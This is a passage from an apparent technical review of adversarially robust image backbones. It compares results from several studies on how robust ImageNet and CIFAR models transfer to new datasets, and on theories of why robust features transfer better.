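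To test the idea, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all twelve datasets to 32 × 32 pixels, enlarged them again, and repeated the transfer experiments. Here are some clean accuracies for linear probing on ResNet-50, in percent.

| Dataset | Original images: standard | Original images: ε = 3 | Shrunk and enlarged: standard | Shrunk and enlarged: ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 37.10 | 13.85 | 22.98 |
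| Caltech-256 | 82.21 | 75.42 | 42.73 | 59.79 |
| Cars | 44.52 | 40.34 | 13.16 | 24.19 |
| Food | 65.49 | 58.90 | 36.46 | 46.45 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 82.54 | 53.98 | 69.43 |

The robust model now outperforms the standard one on all five datasets, after doing worse on all five. Across the ten non-CIFAR datasets, this network's best budget moves to between 1 and 5, and is 3 for seven of them. Utrera and colleagues got a similar result on Caltech-101 at 32 × 32, where their ℓ2 robust model scored 83.7% and the standard one 79.1% after they retrained three blocks.

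The pattern is weaker with full fine-tuning. The best budgets for the shrunken datasets range from 0.1 on Flowers to 5 on DTD. On Birdsnap, Flowers and Food, the best robust ResNet-50 beats the standard one by less than a third of a point.

Salman and colleagues acknowledge that resolution is only a proxy for granularity. They had no direct measure and called their evidence inconclusive. Shrinking an image deletes information, which is why even the robust backbone loses 13 points on Pets. It also produces blurry pictures unlike the ones the standard backbone learned from, so the robust backbone may perform better because it copes better with blur.

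Distance between classes also doesn't explain why shrinking the images raised the best budget. Enlarging a CIFAR image increases its distance from other images, but Pets photographs start out large. Averaging their pixels into blocks and then copying the blocks back can't move them further apart, so if distance set the best budget, shrinking should have lowered that budget or left it unchanged. More plausibly, shrinking removes fine detail that the standard backbone relies on and the robust backbone already ignores. This explanation keeps the hypothesis's claim about fine detail but drops its claim about distance.

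Granularity, in the everyday sense of how alike the classes look to a person, doesn't predict the best budget well either. Aircraft consists of 100 similar-looking aircraft variants, yet the ResNet-50 does best on it at ε = 1 and still matches the standard model at ε = 5. On Caltech-256, whose classes are very different objects, the same network loses 11 points by ε = 5.

In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025), a standard Swin transformer adversarially fine-tuned at a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 reached 79.97% clean accuracy on Caltech-256 but only 7.70% on Aircraft. Starting with clean images and gradually raising the budget to 4/255 gave 73.80% on Aircraft, so the aircraft classes were still separable at that budget and the fixed-budget training had failed to learn them. This is another reason for caution about attributing such gaps between datasets to class granularity.

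### ℓ2 or ℓ∞?

Utrera and colleagues compare three robust models with a standard one on six datasets. With 3,200 training images and three retrained blocks, average clean accuracy is 84.5% for the model at ℓ2 budget 3, 83.3% at ℓ∞ 4/255, 82.8% at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 79.2% for the standard model. The ℓ2 model's biggest lead over the 4/255 model is on SVHN, where it reaches 85.55% against 81.57%. With 400 CIFAR-10 images, however, the 4/255 model is ahead by 0.3 points.

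In this study, the ℓ2 model outperforms the ℓ∞ models by one or two points, and robust pretraining of any kind outperforms standard pretraining by more than that. The small ℓ2 advantage may not come from the norm, because the study tested only one ℓ2 budget, and even the 4/255 ℓ∞ model had to resist perturbations up to about twice as large in ℓ2 norm.

Salman and colleagues' CIFAR results support the ℓ2 norm even less. Under linear probing, their ResNet-50 at ℓ2 budget 3 beats the one at ℓ∞ 4/255 by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. But the standard baseline listed with the ℓ∞ models is also lower than the one listed with the ℓ2 models, by about the same amounts, so ℓ2's advantage disappears when each robust model is compared with its own baseline.

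The two groups seem to disagree more seriously about the size of the budget. Utrera and colleagues concluded that CIFAR needs a smaller budget than datasets unlike ImageNet. With 3,200 images, raising the ℓ∞ budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 55.79% to 51.34%, slightly below the standard model. The same change raises accuracy on SVHN from 81.57% to 84.40% and on KMNIST from 88.26% to 89.14%. They attribute this to large perturbations destroying low-level features learned from ImageNet, which help classify CIFAR's photographs. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, however, the CIFAR datasets were the ones that benefited from large budgets.

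Most of this conflict comes from differences in the budgets and datasets tested. Even the smaller ℓ∞ budget, 4/255, allows perturbations with a larger ℓ2 norm than the largest ℓ2 budget Salman and colleagues tried, and their CIFAR-100 accuracy starts to fall between ℓ2 budgets of 3 and 5. In their study, tiny budgets worked best on datasets of detailed photographs. Utrera and colleagues compared CIFAR with enlarged images of digits, characters and clothing, and tested no small budgets. Both sets of results are consistent with tiny budgets working best for detailed photographs, a budget near 3 for CIFAR, and perhaps larger budgets for digits and characters.

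The norm doesn't explain the remaining difference. Salman and colleagues also tested ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-100, and going from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered their ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.5 points under linear probing and 0.7 under full fine-tuning. The equivalent drop for Utrera and colleagues was 3.5 points with the full training set. The number of retrained layers is an unlikely cause, because there is no obvious reason why retraining three blocks would do so much worse than retraining none or all of them.

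Differences between the backbones themselves may better explain the difference in results. The 8/255 model that Utrera and colleagues used scores 47.91% on ImageNet, against 54.53% for the one from Salman and colleagues, and was trained with a 20-step attack instead of a 3-step one. Two models labelled 8/255 can differ considerably in how robust they are and how much accuracy they lose in exchange.

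### When the attacker has a larger budget

For robust accuracy, the pretraining budget has to be compared with the budget of the attack on the new task. Linear probing gives the clearest case, because the backbone can't change. Write $h(x)$ for the features of an image and $w_y$ and $w_k$ for the head's weights for the correct class and a wrong class. If $m$ is the correct class's lead in score over the wrong class, its prediction survives an attack whenever

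$$m > \lVert w_y - w_k\rVert \cdot \max_{\delta}\ \lVert h(x+\delta)-h(x)\rVert$$

for every wrong class, where δ ranges over all changes within the attacker's budget. Adversarial linear probing can choose better weights $w$, but it can't reduce how far the features move. Pretraining at 4/255 discourages harmful movement for changes up to 4/255 and puts no direct pressure on anything larger.

Hua and colleagues measured the consequences on Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). They took a Swin-B backbone that was robust at ℓ∞ 4/255 and adversarially fine-tuned it at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack for randomly initialized heads.

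| Parts updated | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only (linear probing) | 73.5 | 30.9 | 42.6 |
| Head and adapters | 68.5 | 36.3 | 32.2 |
| Head and bias terms | 67.3 | 35.9 | 31.4 |
| Head and visual prompts | 67.3 | 34.4 | 32.9 |
| Head and LoRA | 63.3 | 32.4 | 30.9 |
| Whole network | 42.5 | 20.1 | 22.4 |

Linear probing is the best of the six methods at 4/255 and the second worst at 8/255. Hua and colleagues conclude that it gets its robustness mainly from pretraining, which used perturbations only up to 4/255, while the other methods get theirs mainly from adversarial fine-tuning at 8/255. When they first trained the head adversarially and then updated adapters, LoRA or bias terms, robust accuracy rose to between 74.3% and 75.2% at 4/255 and between 37.0% and 38.4% at 8/255.

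Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't run the most direct test, repeating the experiment with a backbone pretrained at 8/255. The table also gives a reason not to rely on the fine-tuning budget alone, since full fine-tuning from a random head came last at both budgets even though it trained on attacks at 8/255.

Inherited robustness fades beyond the pretraining budget but does not vanish, since linear probing still gets 30.9% at 8/255. A weak attack can make the decline look much smaller. Under ten-step PGD at 8/255, linear probing scored 45.45%, the highest of the six methods, so testing with PGD alone would have missed the budget mismatch.

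Stanford Dogs is also an unusually favourable case for inherited robustness, because its creators built it from ImageNet photographs. Adversarial pretraining probably included these breeds, and perhaps some of the same pictures. On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, Hua and colleagues attacked at 4/255, the budget the backbone was trained for. Linear probing reached 40.4%, compared with 49.7% for full fine-tuning. A matching budget doesn't help much if the frozen features suit the new task poorly.

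The perturbation budgets used for ImageNet pretraining and CIFAR evaluation usually differ. Shafahi and colleagues noted that robust ImageNet models can't withstand ℓ∞ budgets as large as those that CIFAR models can, and their ResNet-50 scored roughly 27% on ImageNet under 20-step PGD at 5/255. Researchers usually attack CIFAR at 8/255. At that budget, the Swin-B backbone of Hua and colleagues reached 26.6% on CIFAR-10 with adversarial linear probing and 54.9% with adversarial full fine-tuning.

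Enlarging images can make a downstream ℓ2 attack exceed the budget used in pretraining. For example, an attack with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 on a CIFAR image grows to about 3.5 when the image is enlarged to ImageNet size, which is more than a pretraining budget of 3. An ℓ∞ budget stays essentially unchanged.

### When the attacker uses a different norm

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* tested what happens when the attack uses a different norm from training. It fine-tuned 40 backbones adversarially at ℓ∞ 4/255, then ran AutoAttack on them with budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2, and 75 in ℓ1. (The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so a budget of 75 can turn 75 values from 0 to 1.) The paper also measured accuracy on clean images and on images with common corruptions such as blur and snow.

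The study calculated the correlation between model rankings for each pair of these five conditions, then averaged the absolute values. An average of 1 would mean that the rankings in every pair were either identical or exactly reversed. The average was 0.795 for all the models and 0.714 for those with robust pretraining, the lowest of the six kinds of pretraining. So a good result against ℓ∞ attacks may be a poorer guide to performance under other conditions for robust backbones than for others.

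This is weak evidence that robust pretraining makes a model's protection more lopsided. The correlation was computed from ten models, made by fine-tuning only five robust backbones with two loss functions each. It ranged from 0.568 on Caltech-101 to 0.877 on a satellite-image dataset. Because it compares rankings, it also doesn't measure how much accuracy any model loses when the norm changes.

Even within one norm, a single test budget can pick a misleading winner. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* proposes a measure called expected robustness, which averages accuracy over every budget from zero to a chosen limit $\varepsilon_g$:

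$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}\, d\varepsilon$$

For a robust ResNet-50 adapted to Cars, adversarial fine-tuning at a fixed budget of 4/255 gave 45.8% robust accuracy at that budget, against 44.2% when the training budget rose gradually. Averaged over all budgets up to 4/255 (expected robustness), the gradual schedule did better, with 62.3% against 59.6%. Training at the fixed budget is better only if attackers nearly always use the full 4/255. Expected robustness doesn't cover attacks above the maximum budget, so it can't be used to detect a mismatch like the one on Stanford Dogs.

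A more complete test would follow the design of *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), which trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against several kinds of attack, each at a range of budgets, and tested every network against every attack. The transfer studies cover only some of these combinations. Hua and colleagues used one pretraining budget and two attack budgets, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* used one fine-tuning norm and three attack norms. Varying the pretraining budget as well would show whether a backbone pretrained at 8/255 closes the gap on Stanford Dogs, and how much accuracy it loses at 4/255.

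## Why would robust features transfer better?

Nobody has established why robust backbones often give higher clean accuracy on new tasks. Salman and colleagues called this an open problem in 2020, and researchers have tested most of the proposed explanations only indirectly. The best-supported explanation is that adversarial training makes features less specialized to the source dataset, which helps when the new images look unlike ImageNet and hurts when they look similar. A separate theory, about "purified" neurons, explains inherited robustness but doesn't predict a gain in clean accuracy. Accuracies below are for clean images unless stated otherwise.

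### Robust and non-robust features

The most widely cited explanation starts from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero over the dataset. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has chosen the worst change δ within the budget $\mathcal{S}$:

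$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's class, but small changes to the image can make it misleading. For example, photographs of one class might happen to contain a faint checkerboard pattern, weaker than one brightness level. A classifier could use the pattern to predict the class, but an attacker could erase or reverse it with an invisible change. Ordinary training rewards the use of any predictive feature, while adversarial training penalizes reliance on non-robust ones.

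To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A network trained on it still scored 63.3% on the original, correctly labelled test set, compared with 95.3% for training on the ordinary images and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images from one class received the same new label, so that every dog became a ship, for example. The visible content now consistently indicated the wrong answer, but the network still scored 43.7%.

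Non-robust features help a classifier with new images from the same dataset, but this explains why robust models transfer better only if those features help much less on other datasets. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* suggests that adversarial training keeps the features that don't depend on quirks of the source data, which would explain why robust models do worse on ImageNet and better elsewhere. But Ilyas and colleagues didn't test other datasets, and a faint pattern that predicts classes in ImageNet photographs could easily predict them in other photographs too.

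Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran a related test that varied the learning method instead of the dataset. They built one version of CIFAR-10 containing only the features used by a robust classifier and another containing only those used by a standard classifier. They then trained networks on each version in four ways: ordinary supervised learning, contrastive learning (matching different views of the same picture), filling in masked patches, and removing noise. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from the original images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones.

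Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training. Both sets of features came from supervised classifiers, so their origin alone can't explain why only the robust set worked well with other training methods. The result makes it more plausible that non-robust features are narrow in other ways too, but it isn't evidence about new datasets.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Discarding them would then reduce accuracy on any task that depends on such details. Strongly robust backbones lose accuracy under linear probing on Birdsnap and Pets, which fits this view better than the view that the discarded features are useful only on ImageNet.

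There may also be fewer non-robust features to discard than the theory suggests. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than non-robust features, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. Closing such a blind spot would make a network more robust without removing any useful feature, and there would be no obvious reason for it to improve transfer.

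A robust feature isn't necessarily general. Terzi and colleagues found that a robust CIFAR-10 network strongly associated the colour green with the class "frog". Green is a robust feature because a small perturbation can't change a picture's overall colour much, but its link to frogs is a quirk of the dataset.

### Features closer to human perception

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes adversarial training as a prior, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. People don't notice small pixel changes. A network trained to ignore them should rely on features more like the ones people use, and such features might be useful for many visual tasks.

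Their main test tried to turn features back into pictures. They took two images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and changed the first until its features $R$ matched those of the second:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

With a standard network, the resulting image had nearly the same features as $x_2$ but often still looked like $x_1$. With a robust network, it came to resemble $x_2$, even for images from classes absent from the training data and for structured random patterns. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how far $x_1$ could change, they couldn't match the robust features closely until the limit was much larger than the perturbations allowed in training. They also increased features one at a time, and with the robust network this added recognizable things to the image, such as stripes or red limbs.

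These results show that robust features retain general visual content, but not that a new classifier can use it. Raw pixels contain everything in an image, yet a linear classifier trained on them performs poorly on most photographs. Engstrom and colleagues didn't measure accuracy on new tasks in their main experiments. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the accuracy losses on Birdsnap and Pets, because people can still tell the animals apart after a change of about two brightness levels per pixel.

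Utrera and colleagues looked for human-like features after transfer by using influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects the model's answer on a test image. Imagine giving one training image slightly more weight and retraining. The estimated effect on the loss for the test image is

$$-\,\nabla \ell(x_{\text{train}},\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(x_{\text{test}},\theta^*)$$

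where $\theta^*$ is the trained weights, $\ell$ is the loss on a single image, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix describing how the average training loss curves around $\theta^*$. Two images influence each other strongly when they push the weights in related directions.

A standard and a robust ResNet-50 were fine-tuned on the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, with three blocks retrained. The most influential training image had the same label as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust model and 55.1% for the standard one. At least three of the five most influential images had the same label as the test image 77.3% of the time for the robust model and 53.8% for the standard one. In one example, the most influential image for a blue car was a similar blue car for the robust model and a red truck for the standard one.

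Utrera and colleagues argue that the robust model's higher accuracy, a difference they put at about 5 points, can't alone explain a gap this wide. That is reasonable, but they compare only one pair of models on one dataset, CIFAR-10, which is among the datasets where robust backbones help most. Checking whether the pattern disappears on Pets or Flowers, where robust backbones hardly help, would be more informative. A model that has learned the classes well may also group same-class images together for many other reasons, so the pattern in the influence scores could be a result of better transfer rather than its cause.

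The scores are approximate. The formula describes a tiny change in weighting around an optimum, and Utrera and colleagues warn that the top five images are less reliable than the top one because images can interact. They also inverted the Hessian using every singular value above $10^{-20}$. Inverting values that small can greatly magnify numerical error, so the exact rankings deserve some caution.

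### Shapes and textures

Standard ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on shape. If adversarial training makes a network rely more on shape, its features might transfer better to digits, clothing and other images with unfamiliar textures.

Researchers can check for this bias with Stylized ImageNet, in which each photograph is repainted in the style of an unrelated painting. This replaces the textures but leaves most outlines intact. Utrera and colleagues found that a robust ResNet-50 classified 20.1% of these images correctly without further training, compared with 11.4% for a standard one. After fine-tuning on Stylized ImageNet, the scores were 64.2% and 36.1%. (Their text says that they retrained only the last layer for this test, but the table's caption says three blocks.) Salman and colleagues also found that robust models did better on Stylized ImageNet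 before and after fine-tuning.

Utrera and colleagues also removed the finest details from Caltech-101 photographs by deleting roughly the highest 14% of their frequencies. After fine-tuning, the robust model reached 85.3% accuracy and the standard one 80.7%. This could mean that robust models prefer shapes, or more simply that they depend less on fine detail of any kind.

Salman and colleagues compared adversarially robust models with models trained on stylized (repainted) photographs to reduce their reliance on texture. The robust models transferred better on every dataset they considered, so insensitivity to texture can't be the whole explanation. It could still be part of it, because training on stylized photographs may damage other useful features, such as natural colours.

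The link between shape bias and robustness is also weak. Utrera and colleagues used three steps of PGD to attack three networks that had not been adversarially trained. At the smaller of their two perturbation budgets, the network trained on ImageNet had a robust accuracy of 52.1%. Accuracy rose to 53.9% when stylized versions of the images were added to the training set, but fell to 39.6% when they replaced the photographs. Some of that drop probably reflects lower accuracy on ordinary photographs.

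Results on DTD, a texture dataset, also count against this explanation. The best robust models did at least as well on it as the standard ones, but a network that relied on shape instead of texture should do badly on it.

### Less information about the source dataset

Terzi and colleagues explain the gain in terms of information. Their argument starts with how sensitive a network's features $z$ are to its input $x$. For a small ℓ2 change of length ε, they show that

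$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x+\delta)\,\big\|\,p(z|x)\big) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the distribution of features changes. The largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, $\lambda_1$, measures the network's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction. Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like a penalty on $\lambda_1$.

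Training with random noise of the same length gives a similar formula, but with the average sensitivity over all directions instead of the largest. If a network were sensitive in only one of an image's 150,528 directions, training with noise would penalize that sensitivity 150,528 times less than adversarial training. This may be why the noise-trained model of Utrera and colleagues transferred better than the standard model but not as well as the adversarially trained ones.

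Lower sensitivity means the features carry less information about the input, which seems to contradict Engstrom and colleagues' finding that images can be approximately reconstructed from them. Terzi and colleagues resolve this by counting only "effective" information, which is what remains after adding a suitable amount of noise to the network's weights. A robust network can keep traces of an image's details without using them to classify it. Optimizing a picture to match the image's features can recover those traces, and a new classifier might be able to use some of them.

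They then apply the same reasoning to the weights. Adversarial training reduces the information that the weights hold about the source dataset, so the network is less specialized to it. A standard backbone should therefore be better for new tasks close to the source, and a robust backbone better for distant ones. They test this prediction with two ResNet-50 backbones pretrained on ImageNet, one standard and one robust at ε = 3. The table gives accuracy in percent.

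| New dataset | Standard | Robust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 50.46 | 76.90 | +26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.72 | 93.78 | +9.1 |
| MNIST | 93.91 | 98.03 | +4.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.38 | 90.09 | +3.7 |
| Flowers | 95.48 | 93.15 | −2.3 |
| Cars | 50.12 | 40.47 | −9.7 |
| Indoor scenes | 72.84 | 63.06 | −9.8 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 53.58 | 35.91 | −17.7 |
| Stanford Dogs | 88.39 | 66.25 | −22.1 |

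The largest loss is on Stanford Dogs, whose pictures come from ImageNet. Terzi and colleagues found that the robust model's advantage tracks the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the work needed to turn one collection of features into another.

However, every dataset with a gain consists of tiny images enlarged to ImageNet size, and every dataset with a loss consists of detailed photographs. CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles, which ImageNet also contains. Distance from ImageNet is therefore confounded with resolution. Shrinking ordinary photographs is enough to turn a loss into a gain.

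Their experiments with CIFAR backbones better separate the effects of similarity and resolution, because all the images are small. Starting from CIFAR-100, the robust backbone beat the standard one by 15.0 points on SVHN and 15.5 on MNIST, but lost by 5.7 on CIFAR-10, the dataset most similar to CIFAR-100. Shafahi and colleagues had also found a loss when transferring from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. So similarity to the source dataset matters even when resolution barely changes.

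The robust backbone did worse than the standard one from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, but won by 9.2 points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. Distance between the datasets can't explain this reversal, because an ordinary distance is the same both ways. Terzi and colleagues suggest that a standard network trained on the simpler dataset discards features needed for the more complex one, while a robust network keeps them.

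Another of their results makes it doubtful that standard networks discard so much. The table shows how accuracy changed as they retrained more of a standard and a robust ResNet-50, both pretrained on CIFAR-100. Each cell gives the standard model's accuracy, then the robust model's.

| Parts retrained | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer and the normalization before it | 55.60 / 70.61 | 79.46 / 94.96 |
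| Final layer and all normalization layers | 91.12 / 91.34 | 97.75 / 98.33 |
| Whole network | 96.60 / 96.63 | 99.22 / 99.24 |

Normalization layers rescale and shift the network's internal signals. Retraining them while keeping the convolutional filters fixed cuts the robust model's lead on house numbers from 15 points to 0.2. The standard model's filters must therefore have been able to detect most of what the task needed. Much of the robust backbone's advantage may come from features that are already scaled suitably for unfamiliar images. The same could be true of ImageNet backbones, but this experiment used only backbones trained on CIFAR-100.

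### A theorem about shared features

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, proved that adversarial training can improve transfer in a simple model. There are $T$ source tasks, each with two classes. An image from task $t$ is

$$x = y\,B a_t + \text{noise}$$

where $y$ is the label, +1 or −1. The matrix $B$ describes a small set of $r$ directions that all tasks share, within the much larger space of $p$ pixel values. The vector $a_t$ says how task $t$ uses those directions, and its length measures how easy the task is. Pretraining fits a linear classifier $\beta_t$ to each source task and combines them to estimate the shared directions. Transfer then fits a new head on clean images from a new task that uses the same directions.

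Their main theorem concerns ℓ2 attacks when the source tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose that a fixed fraction of the tasks is easy, with signals at least of order $\alpha_T$, and that these easy tasks cover all the shared directions. If the budget ε lies between the signal strengths of the hard and easy tasks, and there is enough source data, then with high probability

$$\text{error in the shared directions} \ \lesssim\ \frac{1}{\alpha_T}\left(\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{p\,r^2}{nT}}+\sqrt{\frac{r^2\log n}{nT}}\right)$$

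where $n$ is the number of images in the smallest source task and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Standard training has the same bound without the factor $1/\alpha_T$. So the stronger the signals of the easy tasks, the more adversarial training helps.

A short calculation shows why. In this model, the loss of a classifier β under the worst ℓ2 attack is

$$-\langle \beta, \hat\mu_t\rangle + \varepsilon\lVert\beta\rVert_2, \qquad \lVert\beta\rVert_2\le 1$$

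where $\hat\mu_t$ is the task's estimated signal. If the signal has length 1 and ε is 3, any classifier other than zero makes the loss worse, so training sets β to zero and the task drops out. If the signal has length 10, β points in the signal's direction at full length. The shared directions then come only from the easy tasks, where the same amount of noise tilts the estimate about a tenth as much as it would in a task of length 1. Adversarial training does badly on the hard source tasks and still learns better features for the new one.

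A second theorem covers ℓ∞ attacks, which add a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights and so push small weights to zero. If only about $s$ of the $p$ pixel values carry a signal, the term $\sqrt{p/(nT)}$ in the error bound becomes $\sqrt{s^2/(nT)}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. This improves the bound when $s^2$ is much smaller than $p$.

Deng and colleagues show that without such structure, standard training already comes close to the best possible error, so adversarial training has little left to improve. The theorem thus gives conditions under which robust pretraining helps, not a general reason to expect that it will.

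The theorem matches the experiments only partly. It explains how a backbone can get worse at its source task but better for transfer. But the benefit comes entirely from the source tasks, so the theorem doesn't explain why the same ImageNet backbone helps on CIFAR-10 and hurts on Birdsnap. The improvement in the bound also doesn't depend on how many images the new task has, whereas Utrera and colleagues saw the robust model's lead shrink as they added data. However, they retrained three blocks, while the theorem assumes a frozen backbone.

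Deng and colleagues also tested transfer to CIFAR with real networks. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on a tenth of ImageNet, then added the remaining images with pseudo-labels (labels guessed by an earlier model). On CIFAR-10, adversarial pretraining at ε = 1 raised accuracy from 73.0% to 82.8% without the extra images and from 78.8% to 87.8% with all of them. The two techniques therefore help in largely separate ways. They didn't test whether adversarial training on ImageNet neglects the harder classes, which is the mechanism in the proof.

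### Purified neurons and inherited robustness

In *Feature Purification* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li proposed that standard training produces neurons that each respond to a mixture of features, and that adversarial training separates these mixtures so that each neuron responds to one feature or very few. Xing, Lin and colleagues used this idea in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) to explain how downstream models inherit robustness (accuracy under attack).

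They assume a sparse-coding model, in which each image is a mixture of a few active features out of many possible ones:

$$Z = MX + \xi$$

Here $Z$ is the image, $X$ lists the strengths of $d$ hidden features, $M$ is a fixed rotation that mixes them, and ξ is noise. About $k$ features are active in any one image, with $k$ much smaller than $d$, and the label depends directly on $X$. The network has one layer of neurons, each of which outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold.

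Suppose one neuron responds to both wheels and beaks. A photograph of a car activates it because of the wheels. An attacker can then add a trace of "beak" too faint to see, and the active neuron passes it on to the classifier. With purified neurons, separate neurons respond to wheels and beaks. The beak neuron stays off because the car has no beak and the added trace is too weak to activate it, so the attacker can change the output only through features that are in the picture.

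Suppose 1,000 features count equally towards the answer and 10 are active in a given image. The damage from a small attack is proportional to $\sqrt{10}$ if all neurons are pure, but to $\sqrt{1000}$, ten times as much, if mixed neurons expose every feature.

Within their model, Xing and colleagues prove that many networks come close to the lowest possible loss on clean images, including ones with heavily mixed neurons, so the ordinary training loss does not favor pure neurons. Networks that come close to the lowest loss under attack, however, must have almost entirely pure neurons. The proof applies to these networks however they are trained, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li analyzed training with a particular optimizer.

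Their Proposition 6.1 extends the result to a new task. The new images must follow the same sparse-coding model with the same $M$, though the labels may differ. One freezes the backbone and trains a new head on clean images. Let $L_0$ be the resulting loss on clean images and $L_\varepsilon$ the loss under attack, for a suitably small budget ε. If the backbone minimizes the adversarial pretraining loss and every neuron has exactly one feature, then

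$$L_\varepsilon - L_0 = \Theta(\varepsilon\sqrt{k}) + O(\psi)$$

where Θ means "of the same order as" and ψ is a term that vanishes as the problem grows. The attack does only the unavoidable damage to the active features. The proposition also states that some backbones that minimize the clean pretraining loss suffer much greater damage.

The part of the result about standard pretraining shows that a fragile backbone can exist, not that ordinary training always finds one. The part about robust pretraining assumes perfect purification, but the earlier result guarantees only that the share of mixed neurons becomes very small.

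Xing and colleagues tested the idea on a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 by replacing its final layer and training a new one, also on CIFAR-10. The last column shows robust accuracy (%) under PGD with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255.

| Pretraining | Training of the new head | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 95.5 | 0.1 |
| Standard | Adversarial | 47.7 | 10.9 |
| Adversarial | Standard | 84.7 | 42.9 |
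| Adversarial | Adversarial | 83.6 | 48.4 |

Most of the robustness clearly comes from the backbone. But the downstream task here is the same as the pretraining task, which makes robustness as easy as possible to inherit, although Xing and colleagues report similar results after pretraining on CIFAR-100. Their direct evidence for purification comes from looking at the first-layer filters, which each contain fewer colours in the robust network. This provides little evidence about the deeper layers, whose features matter most for linear probing.

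They also extend the theory to contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognize whether two images are views of the same photograph. An attacker who adds a trace of a beak to one view of a car barely changes the comparison, because the other view has no beak. If the second image is a bird, the trace makes the two look more alike. Adversarial training therefore purifies neurons mainly through pairs of different photographs. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial contrastive pretraining followed by a standard head gave 39.3% robust accuracy, slightly below the 42.9% from supervised pretraining.

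### Why some datasets gain almost nothing

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Shape bias could be one consequence of losing fragile features, and purification describes what might happen inside the network as its sensitivity falls. The disagreement is over what adversarial training discards. If non-robust features are shortcuts, discarding them should not reduce accuracy on a new task, but if they are details such as whiskers and noses, accuracy should fall wherever such details matter.

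DTD, Pets and Flowers, the datasets with almost no gain under linear probing, help to decide between these views. Their figures come from Salman and colleagues' search over budgets as small as ε = 0.01, where a "robust" backbone is nearly a standard one. If robustness hurts on a dataset, the search can select a tiny budget, so the reported gain can be near zero instead of negative. Terzi and colleagues used ε = 3 without a search, and their robust backbone lost 2.3 points on Flowers.

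We would expect such a loss if non-robust features include useful details. Terzi and colleagues' account also predicts it for tasks close to ImageNet, and Pets is very close, since ImageNet has 118 classes of dog and five of domestic cat. A standard backbone has already learned to tell many of these breeds apart, so less specialized features offer little benefit. DTD fits this account less well because ImageNet has no classes for textures such as "striped" or "bubbly", though its photographs contain many textured surfaces.

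The other explanations don't account for these datasets. A preference for human-like features should help with cats, dogs and flowers, which people recognize easily. Deng and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain why the gain would vary between new tasks that share the same features, and the theory of purified neurons doesn't address gains in clean accuracy.

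## How much robustness survives ordinary training on a new task?

A robust backbone usually keeps some of its robust accuracy if it stays frozen while a new head trains on clean images. Fine-tuning the whole network on clean images usually removes most of that accuracy, and sometimes nearly all of it, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, though more can remain under weaker attacks. Accuracies below are robust accuracies after standard fine-tuning unless labelled otherwise.

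### Retraining a robust network block by block

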